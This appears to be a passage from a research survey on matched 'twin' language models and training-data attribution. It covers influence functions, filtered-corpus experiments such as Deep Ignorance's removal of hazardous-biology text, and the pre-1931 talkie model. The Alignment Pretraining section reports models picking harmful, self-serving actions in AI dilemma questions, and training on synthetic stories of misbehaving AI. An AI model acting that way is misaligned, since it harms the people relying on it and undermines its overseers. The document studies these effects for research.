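5. The chain rule turns this movement into a change in the loss on the query z′. Multiplying by −1/n gives the predicted effect of removing z:

loss after removal − loss before ≈ (1/n) ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Without the constant 1/n, this is the influence score I(z, z′). A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z supported the model's output.

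The estimate can be close, as in a toy case where the model is one number θ, fitted to ten numbers with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is their average, say 5, and H is 1. For an example with the value 14, the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts θ by −0.9, to 4.1. The true new average is 4. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) also found a close match between predicted and actual changes for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

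Large networks break the assumptions behind the derivation. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and H may have no inverse. Researchers often make H invertible by adding a small constant to it, a step called damping.

### Three approximations to the Hessian

The largest network in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments has 356 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than 10¹⁷ entries. To make the calculation feasible, they compress each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. They also scale the gradients to the same length, so that an example with a large gradient does not rank highly for every query. The score becomes a cosine similarity:

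I(z, z′) ≈ cos(Ĥ^(−1/2) g_z′, Ĥ^(−1/2) g_z)

where g is a compressed gradient and Ĥ is an approximation to the Hessian. They compared three choices of Ĥ:

- GradSim uses the identity matrix. It ignores curvature and simply compares the two gradients.
- TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimates Ĥ from how the components of the gradients vary together, in both the training sentences and the queries. Including the queries gives less weight to whatever they all share, such as the wording of a question template.
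- K-FAC uses the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the Hessian and depends on words sampled from the model's own predictions. It treats each weight matrix separately and assumes that the matrix's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. Two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, can then replace a very large one. For a layer with 768 × 3,072 weights, K-FAC needs about 10 million numbers instead of 5.6 trillion.

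EK-FAC refines K-FAC by correcting its curvature estimates with another pass over the data. In a small comparison, K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked sentences almost identically (a rank correlation of at least 0.97), so Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC.

### Isolate, verify, retrieve

Sindlinger and colleagues first split the corpus into sentences that contain the target knowledge and a base corpus of everything else, then train the ablated model on the base corpus.

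Next they verify that the full model learned the target knowledge from the removed sentences. Each test query has a correct version s⁺ and one or more incorrect versions s⁻, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A query is usable if it meets both conditions:

- full model: log p(s⁺) > log p(s⁻) for every s⁻;
- ablated model: log p(s⁺) ≤ log p(s⁻) for at least one s⁻.

In the retrieval stage, they rank the full model's training sentences by the influence contrast:

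ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

The two versions share most of their words, so the subtraction should cancel the influence of sentences that are merely about boys or injuries. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contain the target knowledge. Sindlinger and colleagues use the ablated model only to select the queries. They run the attribution methods on the full model, so the false alarms in this test are base-corpus sentences that rank highly for that model.

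They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and permissively licensed text. They chose four grammatical phenomena:

- existential "there" with a quantifier: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars";
- reflexives, as in the example about the boy;
- wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?";
- negative polarity items: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

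For reflexives and negative polarity items, the filter deleted every sentence containing a relevant word. For the other two, it searched for the construction in automatically parsed sentences.

The facts come from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model has to rank the right answer above all other candidates in three differently worded sentences. Common Corpus supports few of these facts, so Sindlinger and colleagues also trained models on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They tested only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences. For each fact that the full model had learned, they deleted every sentence that names both entities. They also deleted sentences that name only one of them, unless that entity is mentioned 30,000 or more times in the corpus.

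### What the ablated models could still do

The table gives the results for the largest models.

| Target knowledge | Test items | Full model's accuracy | Ablated model's accuracy | Usable queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 |
| Wh-islands | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 |
| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 |
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 |
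| Facts, Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 |

Guessing would score 50% on the grammatical pairs and almost zero on the facts. Filtering lowered scores by 32 points on negative polarity items and, at 1.3 billion tokens, by 44.2 points on reflexives. These are clearer negative cases than most earlier filtered-corpus studies produced, probably because an ablated model that has never seen "himself" has little basis for choosing it over "herself".

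The other two constructions are weaker test cases. The ablated model still handled existential "there" well, perhaps because some relevant sentences got past the filter, which found only 78% of them in a hand-checked sample. On wh-islands, even the full model scored only 8.7 points above chance.

An ablated model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Sindlinger and colleagues first tried the negative polarity pairs in BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs. At 130 million tokens, the ablated model scored 63.0% and the full model 47.3%. In some of these pairs, only the incorrect sentence contains a negative polarity item, as in "Many skateboards ever roll". The ablated model's training data did not contain "ever", so the model gave the sentence a low probability regardless of its grammar. The researchers switched to pairs from another collection.

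Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by only 3.7 points for Common Corpus and 3.2 for Wikipedia, but more individual answers changed than these net figures suggest. The full Common Corpus model answered 113 of the supported facts correctly. The ablated model lost 52 of them and kept 61, but it also got 30 facts right that the full model had got wrong. On Wikipedia, the ablated model lost 261, kept 398 and gained 158. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. With "Warsaw" removed, for example, the model can answer "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital.

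Chance may also account for some of the differences. The two models in a pair start from the same weights but see their data in different orders, and the experiment has only one pair for each condition. If chance produced most of the 30 gains, it may have produced a similar number of the 52 losses, and the removed text would not explain those losses.

For the smallest reflexive models, at 68 million tokens, the ablated model scored higher than the full one (61.7% to 58.1%), so filtering did not measurably reduce the score. Yet 276 pairs met the criterion for usable queries, while 312 changed in the opposite direction. A criterion applied to one query at a time can therefore select noise. This risk is much lower in the largest models for negative polarity items (33 usable pairs and one opposite change) and existential "there" (69 and one).

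The results also depend on how the models score a sentence. Adding up log probabilities penalises sentences with more tokens, and the tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexives whole. When Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for length, the usable reflexive queries fell from 354 to 222, and K-FAC's precision on them rose from 30% to 46%. For negative polarity items, the usable queries fell from 33 to 8 and precision fell from 51% to 28%.

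### How much of the removed text the methods found

Precision at 10 for the 5.6-billion-token models was as follows.

| Target knowledge | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

TrackStar did best on facts, and K-FAC came close, but precision peaked at 35% for Common Corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. These figures are still far better than chance, because the researchers mixed the sentences for each fact with five million others.

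The comparison also included BM25, a keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives. The test almost guarantees this result, because the filter counts any sentence with a reflexive as a target, and "himself" is the word that separates the correct version from the incorrect one. BM25 also matched the best influence method on wh-islands but did worse on everything else. Because BM25 doesn't use the model, its success shows that a word search can find these sentences but not that they affected the model.

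Influence functions may also rely on shared words. When K-FAC retrieved a target sentence for a reflexive query, the sentence contained the same reflexive 96% of the time. For negative polarity items, where sentences with "ever" could support a query with "anymore", the retrieved target sentence contained the same item 79% of the time.

The contrast score makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because it requires a known wrong answer that differs only slightly from the right one. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items.

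Sindlinger and colleagues also checked whether retrieval was better on usable queries than on the rest, as it should be if the scores reflect what the model learned from the removed text. Retrieval was better on usable queries under nearly all the thresholds they tried, but only slightly for reflexives and wh-islands. For those two, the methods seem to retrieve target sentences whether or not the pair shows that the model learned from them.

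### Errors or indirect support?

Many of the other sentences that K-FAC retrieved are related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee" is not a reflexive sentence, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten sentences name only one of the two entities, and 19% name both. A sentence about Paris may still make the model more likely to answer "Paris". Oji and colleagues' experiment supports this, since deleting every mention of a subject lowered accuracy more than deleting only the sentences that also contained the answer.

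The scoring rule also exaggerates the methods' errors. It counts a sentence as a target only if it names both entities, but the filter also removed single mentions of less common entities. Some of the sentences scored as errors were therefore among the text removed from the ablated model's training data.

Other results look more like side effects of the method. About 22% of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts are fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to gradient scaling. In a very short sentence, a single name accounts for much of the gradient, and scaling gives that gradient as much weight as one from a full sentence about the city.

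Retraining can show whether such sentences matter. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used EK-FAC to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for the 15 grammatical phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied. The researchers set aside sentences that contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained new models from scratch. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

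Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon, from each of five random starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing these sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25. The effect was fairly specific. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those chosen for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3.

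This is good evidence that non-target sentences can support what a model learns, but the largest losses were mostly in phenomena that the models had barely learned, and the filters define the target narrowly. For one type of reflexive, a sentence counts as a target only if its subject contains a relative clause, so "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" counts as indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues' filter would count the same sentence as a target, so some of the indirect evidence in this experiment is direct evidence in theirs.

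No one has run a comparable retraining experiment on the single-entity sentences that influence functions retrieve for facts. In the closest test, Chang and colleagues gave a trained model with 8 billion parameters one more training step on a retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences chosen by TrackStar raised that probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for those chosen by BM25 and 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact.

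This test favours TrackStar because TrackStar looks for sentences whose gradients match the query's, and a training step moves the weights along such a gradient. The test also measures what a sentence adds at the end of training, not what the model learned from it earlier. Some of TrackStar's results are plausible sources for a guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top result was a biography of another man called Alemayehu. But for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, the top result was a description of a comedy and gaming podcast, which is almost certainly an error.

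### Is retraining the right standard?

The formula often approximates leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, deleted one training example at a time from the data of several small networks and retrained them from their original starting weights. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

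"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" traces most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to three causes. A network retrained from scratch can reach a different solution that fits the data equally well. Damping keeps the estimate close to the original weights. And if training stopped early, further training changes the weights even without removing any data.

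Bae and colleagues therefore propose a different standard, the proximal Bregman response function. It measures how the weights would change if they were adjusted to raise the loss on the deleted example, with penalties for changing the network's other predictions or moving far from the current weights. Influence estimates correlated with this measure at 0.81 to 0.99. In their view, influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one researchers usually want.

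*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained weights gave similar results, so the first of these causes may matter less in some networks. But the problem affects any twin pair, because developers train the ablated model from scratch. When a method ranks the removed text low, its approximation may be poor, or the formula may not measure what the pair measures.

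Random variation between training runs also makes leave-one-out retraining an unstable standard. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw and define an example's influence as the change in the distribution of results when that example is removed. In a simple regression task, removing one example barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run, an effect that comparing averages would have missed.

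Averaging over many runs takes a lot of compute. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of models needed to estimate one example's effect grows with 1/σ², where σ is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that influence functions approximate this average rather than the effect in any particular run, and only under assumptions that often fail in practice.

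A twin pair avoids part of the difficulty because removing thousands of sentences at once should have a much larger effect than removing one. It can also reveal the effect of repeated information, whereas deleting only one of a hundred sentences that state a fact may change nothing. But an influence function scores sentences one at a time, so it has the same problem with groups that Murata and colleagues described for images.

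*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes another standard, the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Because the subsets are random, no one has to decide which sentences contain the concept. Results for large language models are not encouraging so far. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting data.

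Repeating Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment with several random seeds would show which queries the full models consistently get right and the ablated models consistently get wrong. Most of the compute goes to training. The 275 small models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* took about 5,700 GPU-hours to train, while computing the influence scores took 190.

The low precision on facts may be partly due to the small size of the models, which had learned only about a fifth of the facts their data supported. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top results were more likely to state the fact in question when models were larger and trained on more text.

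## Deep Ignorance: matched models with and without hazardous biology text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep hazardous knowledge out of an open model by filtering its training data. Their twin models were about 20 times as large as Sindlinger and colleagues' largest models and were trained on about 100 times as much text. As a stand-in for truly dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The models are matched closely enough to test interpretability methods, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

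### The filter and the 18 models

Every model has 6.9 billion parameters and uses the Pythia architecture. Training starts with 500 billion tokens of web text. A second stage, called annealing, adds 50 billion tokens, half web text and half a mix of academic writing, encyclopedia articles and instruction-following examples. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, confirms that all settings except the training data are identical, so differences in ability can be traced to the data.

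The full filter has three steps:

1. A language model extracts technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as containing the target knowledge. After further checks, 6,178 terms remain on a blocklist.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the corpus. In the first stage of training, 91.58% of documents pass at this point.
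3. A small classifier, trained on labelled papers and web pages, scores the other documents piece by piece. The filter deletes a document if any piece scores above a threshold.

The "strong filter" skips the classifier and deletes everything the blocklist flags, which is 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in annealing. The "weak filter" does the same in the first stage but uses the classifier in annealing, where it deletes 4.96%. The filtered models repeat some of the remaining text, so they still train on 550 billion tokens. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the deleted annealing documents with ones the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

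The blocklist is much broader than the target and includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". In a held-out test it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the filter deleted only 0.94% of first-stage documents. So of the documents that the strong filter deletes, the classifier rated about nine in ten as more likely harmless than not. The twins' training data therefore differs in a wide range of technical biomedical text, so an SAE that finds an immunology feature in only one twin could be correct.

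The suite contains 18 models:

- the unfiltered model, which serves as the full model;
- five models trained with different combinations of filters;
- four checkpoints from the end of the first stage, one of them unfiltered;
- six models with extra training that suppresses the target knowledge after the fact, some of them filtered as well;
- two filtered models that also trained on deliberately false biology.

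With a range of filters, researchers can test whether a method's signal weakens as the filter removes more of the target text, which they can't do with a single pair of models. The signal should weaken if it comes from that text.

### Checking that the filtered models are ignorant

Each WMDP-Bio question has four answers, so random guessing should score 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answers. The researchers therefore made two stricter tests. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust it for length, and count the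 most probable answer as the model's choice.

| Training data | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Classifier used in both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. They look much less ignorant on multiple choice, where they keep 50 to 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Shortcuts probably explain part of this. The researchers used three models to screen for questions that could be answered without seeing the question, but dropped a question only if all three got it right. Those models' overall scores imply that they would still get 27 to 34% of the remaining 868 questions right this way.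 The filtered models score 34 to 35%, so they may know little more than how to spot a likely answer.

General ability hardly changed. The score on MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it scored 54.05% and the unfiltered model scored 47.08%. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 51.87% elsewhere in the same paper, so much of that gain may be measurement noise.

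A filtered model could also do badly because it was trained on fewer exam questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after running the blocklist over them. If unfamiliarity with the format explained the gap, this training should have helped the weak-filter model more than the unfiltered one. On the stricter test, the unfiltered model gained 2.07 points and the weak-filter model gained 1.96. The gap was 9.7 points before the extra training and 9.8 points after, which is good evidence that it reflects a difference in knowledge.

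The unfiltered model is the weaker of the pair for testing because it knows few of the answers. If it guesses at random on the questions it can't answer, its cloze score of 36.34% means that it knows about 15% of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens because the model had reached 50% on the original benchmark, and they used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size with far more training, scored 46.28% on the same cloze test. If a probe fails to find a particular fact in the unfiltered model, the most likely reason is that the model never learned it. Researchers would need to select facts that the unfiltered model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with their queries, and that might leave fewer than 200 of the cloze questions.

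### Information in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using biology it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the target set. EleutherAI reports that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

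To answer such a question, the filtered model has to represent the relevant content of the abstract in its activations. A probe trained on biology passages can therefore decode a lot of information that the model never learned in training. The risk of mistaking this information for learned knowledge is greatest in the easiest experiment to run, in which a researcher gives both models biology papers and other papers and trains a probe to distinguish the two kinds of paper.

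A better test uses prompts that name a subject but leave out the fact in question. For example, a researcher could ask what a certain protein does and probe for the answer before the model produces any of it. The ordinary meaning of the words in the prompt would still help the probe somewhat.

### What researchers have done with the internals

O'Brien and colleagues ask what ignorance looks like inside a model and offer the suite as a testbed for interpretability research. EleutherAI suggests using it for model diffing, which compares the internals of two models to find what differs, and for studying how knowledge develops during training. EleutherAI's download page for the full model, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, lists 101 checkpoints for each first-stage model and 11 for each annealing-stage model. A researcher could use these to check whether the gap in a probe's accuracy between the twins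 grows as the full model trains on more of the target text.

No published study appears to have compared probes or SAEs across the suite, so there are no hit or false-alarm rates to report. The closest result comes from a different set of filtered models.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a model's training while keeping the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared deleting whole documents with filtering individual tokens.

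Deleting whole documents is a poor way to filter out medical text because it leaves many medical passages behind and discards a lot of harmless text. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier marked only 18% as medical, and only half of the tokens in those were medical.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. Removal worked best. An unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with removal, compared with about 1/30 to match the largest model trained with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly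 lowered their accuracy in biology but not in subjects further from medicine.

Rathi and Radford then trained linear probes on the filtered and unfiltered models to separate medical tokens from other tokens. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly less accurate, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Using this probe to test whether a model has learned medicine would therefore produce a false positive on the filtered models nearly as strong as the true positive on the unfiltered ones.

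They suspect that the filtered models distinguish text that was in their training data from text that was not. If so, the probe succeeds because the model has not learned medicine. This problem differs from the falconry probe's reliance on words that both models understand, and it makes a high score on an ablated model even harder to interpret.

Their second probe test avoids the problem by comparing two medical subfields, neurology and infectious disease. A model trained without medical tokens should have seen little text about either. The probes did much worse on models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model, as a sound method should on a twin pair. But they did about as well on the model trained with document filtering as on the unfiltered one. One plausible reason is that many medical passages had slipped through in documents mostly about something else.

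The evidence is thin, though. Rathi and Radford ran the subfield test only on their smallest models, with 61 million parameters, and give the accuracies only in charts. Models that small were too weak for the medical exams, so the only evidence that the filtered ones knew less medicine is that they predicted medical text less well. The Deep Ignorance models would allow the same test at about 100 times the size, and their difference in knowledge has been measured. But Deep Ignorance also removes whole documents, so a probe for subfields might find little difference between its twins.

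A pair of models made with token filtering would differ more narrowly than the Deep Ignorance twins, because the text around each medical passage stays in both corpora. A researcher could also compare masking with removal. If a probe worked on the masked model but not on the one trained with removal, the masked model must have built up the information from medical text in its context, without any training to predict that text. Removal has the drawback of leaving gaps in only the ablated model's text, and a method might detect the effect of those gaps.

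A test of SAEs on such a pair would also be partly circular, because Rathi and Radford used an SAE to decide which tokens were medical. They took 600 features with medical labels from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens on which any of the features was active, and trained a classifier on these labels to filter the whole corpus with less compute. The removed text is therefore roughly the text that one SAE's features mark as medical, which could inflate another SAE's score. Rathi and Radford also trained classifiers on labels that a language model gave to whole sentences or documents. These classifiers were only slightly worse as filters, and a pair built with them would avoid most of the circularity.

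Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training. This is a reason not to split one model into twins partway through, even though doing so could save compute.

### A pair without discussion of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed discussion of AI instead of biology to test whether a model trained on text about AI systems misbehaving is more likely to misbehave itself. Their blocklist covers general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the documents in the first stage of training and 7.88% in the second. They replaced these with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus, so that both models trained on 550 billion tokens.

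The models answered questions about an AI in a high-stakes situation, choosing between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would serve the AI's own ends. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action 50% of the time. On questions drawn from articles and similar sources, the unfiltered model picked it 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

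This pair is a less certain source of ground truth than Deep Ignorance. The filter deliberately keeps basic knowledge about AI, and the questions measure what a model chooses rather than what it knows. Tice and colleagues think it likely that the filtered model is ignorant of the reasoning behind deceptive behaviour by AI systems, but they don't test this directly. The model can also learn about deception and the pursuit of power indirectly, from stories about people, which a filter on AI discussion would not remove.

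That limitation could be useful for testing labels. Suppose an SAE feature in the unfiltered model is labeled "an AI deceiving its developers". If the filtered model has a feature that responds to the same passages, the label is probably too specific, and the feature may represent deception in general.

Tice and colleagues also trained two models on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents. The first model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the second's showed them behaving well. On the article questions, the first model chose the harmful action 51% of the time and the second 9%. Both were trained on a lot of text about AI, so a probe for the topic should succeed on both, but a method meant to measure how a model is inclined to act should distinguish them.

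Tice and colleagues took their unfiltered model from the first stage of Deep Ignorance, so their filtered model could act as a control for the biology pair. The two filters removed similar shares of the first-stage documents, but only one of them targeted biology. If a biology probe loses accuracy on the model without biology text but not on the model without AI text, the loss of text in general can't be the reason. Researchers would have to compare the models as they stood at the end of the first stage, because the two projects used different data after that. They would also have only one training run of each model, so a small difference could still be due to chance. Each run takes roughly 20,000 GPU-hours.

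## Talkie and its modern twin: matched models with and without text after 1930

Talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, differs from its twin in the age of its training text, whereas the Deep Ignorance twins differ because a filter removed text from one shared corpus. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and amount of compute. According to its model card (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*), the twin was also trained on 260 billion tokens and is meant to allow controlled comparisons.

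In this pair, talkie is the ablated model and its modern twin is the full one. The target knowledge is everything people did or discovered after 1930, which is far broader than hazardous biology. But the two models were trained on entirely separate collections of text, so the pair is a weaker control than one made by filtering a single collection.

### What the benchmarks compare

Talkie did about as well as its twin on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues dropped the questions that would be anachronistic in 1930, the gap roughly halved. If talkie lacked only post-1930 knowledge, the gap should have closed. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. Modern web pages about older subjects may also contribute. The twin can learn about Roman law from a recent article,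 for example, so the models may differ even in their knowledge of ancient history.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python programs after reading a few examples in the prompt. These models did far worse than their modern counterparts, and their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. As with the biology abstracts in Deep Ignorance, a probe applied to such a prompt could detect information that the model read in the prompt rather than learned in training.

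### Scans, style and subject matter

Every document from before 1931 has to be transcribed from paper, usually by software that makes mistakes. In controlled experiments with equal compute, Levine and colleagues found that training on raw machine transcriptions gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. An ablated model can therefore do badly on a subject that its training data covered well.

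Writing style can favour either twin. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. One version of the test counts the answer with the highest probability per token as the model's choice. In that version, Talkie chose correctly on 39.5% of the questions that involve filling a gap in a passage, and its twin on 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%. Underwood and colleagues note that modern models can score below chance on the longer answers because they assign a higher probability to modern wording than to authentic period wording. The twin's low score on those questions is therefore poor evidence that it knows less about the period.

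Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to separate the effects of style and topic. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and other models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Removing questions about modern topics hardly changed the scores. Rewriting the remaining questions in an old-fashioned style and setting raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36.2% to 40.0% but lowered that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's score barely changed, so the effect of style varies even among historical models.

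An interpretability method could detect any of these differences. A crosscoder, which learns one set of features for two models, might find features for scanning errors only in talkie and features for website menus only in its twin. Both findings could be correct but unrelated to knowledge from after 1930.

### Text from after the cutoff

Some text from after 1930 got into talkie's training data. Levine and colleagues explain that catalogues misdate some documents, and that old books can contain modern introductions or footnotes. They built a classifier to find such documents by looking for short word sequences typical of later writing, but it missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the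 division of Germany. A probe that detects one of these subjects in talkie may therefore well be correct.

Luo and colleagues found two leaks in their own models. TypewriterLM correctly answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to library catalogues, which date a serial by the year it began, so later volumes passed the date filter. The likely sources are a report on American mineral resources that began in 1882 and a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789.

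Searching a corpus for the same words the filter used can only confirm that the filter ran. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a collection of classical Chinese books selected to exclude anything after 1840. After cleaning, most of the filter's markers were gone, and the remaining matches appeared to be mainly ordinary phrases. A search for other markers then found at least four whole books that were probably from after 1840, and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

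Luo and colleagues also looked for leakage by questioning the models. Their benchmark, History-Event, contains 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They kept 1,744 events whose descriptions did not reveal the year and which a modern language model could explain and date correctly. They then asked each historical model to explain each event and give its year. The strict score requires the right year and correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed score does not require the year.

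| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low scores on events after the cutoff suggest that leakage is limited, but the test is not very sensitive. Even talkie's chat version fails the strict test on about two thirds of events from before its cutoff, so it could fail to recall a later event it had read about. In an earlier run, it correctly dated the New Deal, which came after its cutoff, to 1933.

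The base model's scores are even less informative because base models are poor at answering questions, but the base models are the matched pair. Levine and colleagues trained the chat version further with feedback from Claude, a modern model, and on conversations between Claude and talkie, so that training may have introduced some modern influence.

### Measuring what is missing

Comparing two models' probabilities can reveal missing knowledge without requiring either model to answer questions, provided the comparison accounts for other differences between them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) develops such a measure for Polish. Kocur trained models with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on text from 1800 to 1918 and compared them with models trained on modern Polish. One of the modern models, papuGaPT2, has 124 million parameters, so it is close in size to the 107-million-parameter model.

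Each model scored 14 terms from the period and 14 later ones. Every term completes its own short sentence, such as one about a horse-drawn cab waiting at a gate or a new computer standing on a desk. The cost of a term is

bits per byte = −log₂ p(term | start of the sentence) / number of bytes in the term

For example, the Polish word "komputer" is eight bytes long. If a model gives it a probability of 2⁻³², the loss is 32/8 = 4 bits per byte. With a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, the loss is 1.25 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes lets us compare models that split words into different tokens.

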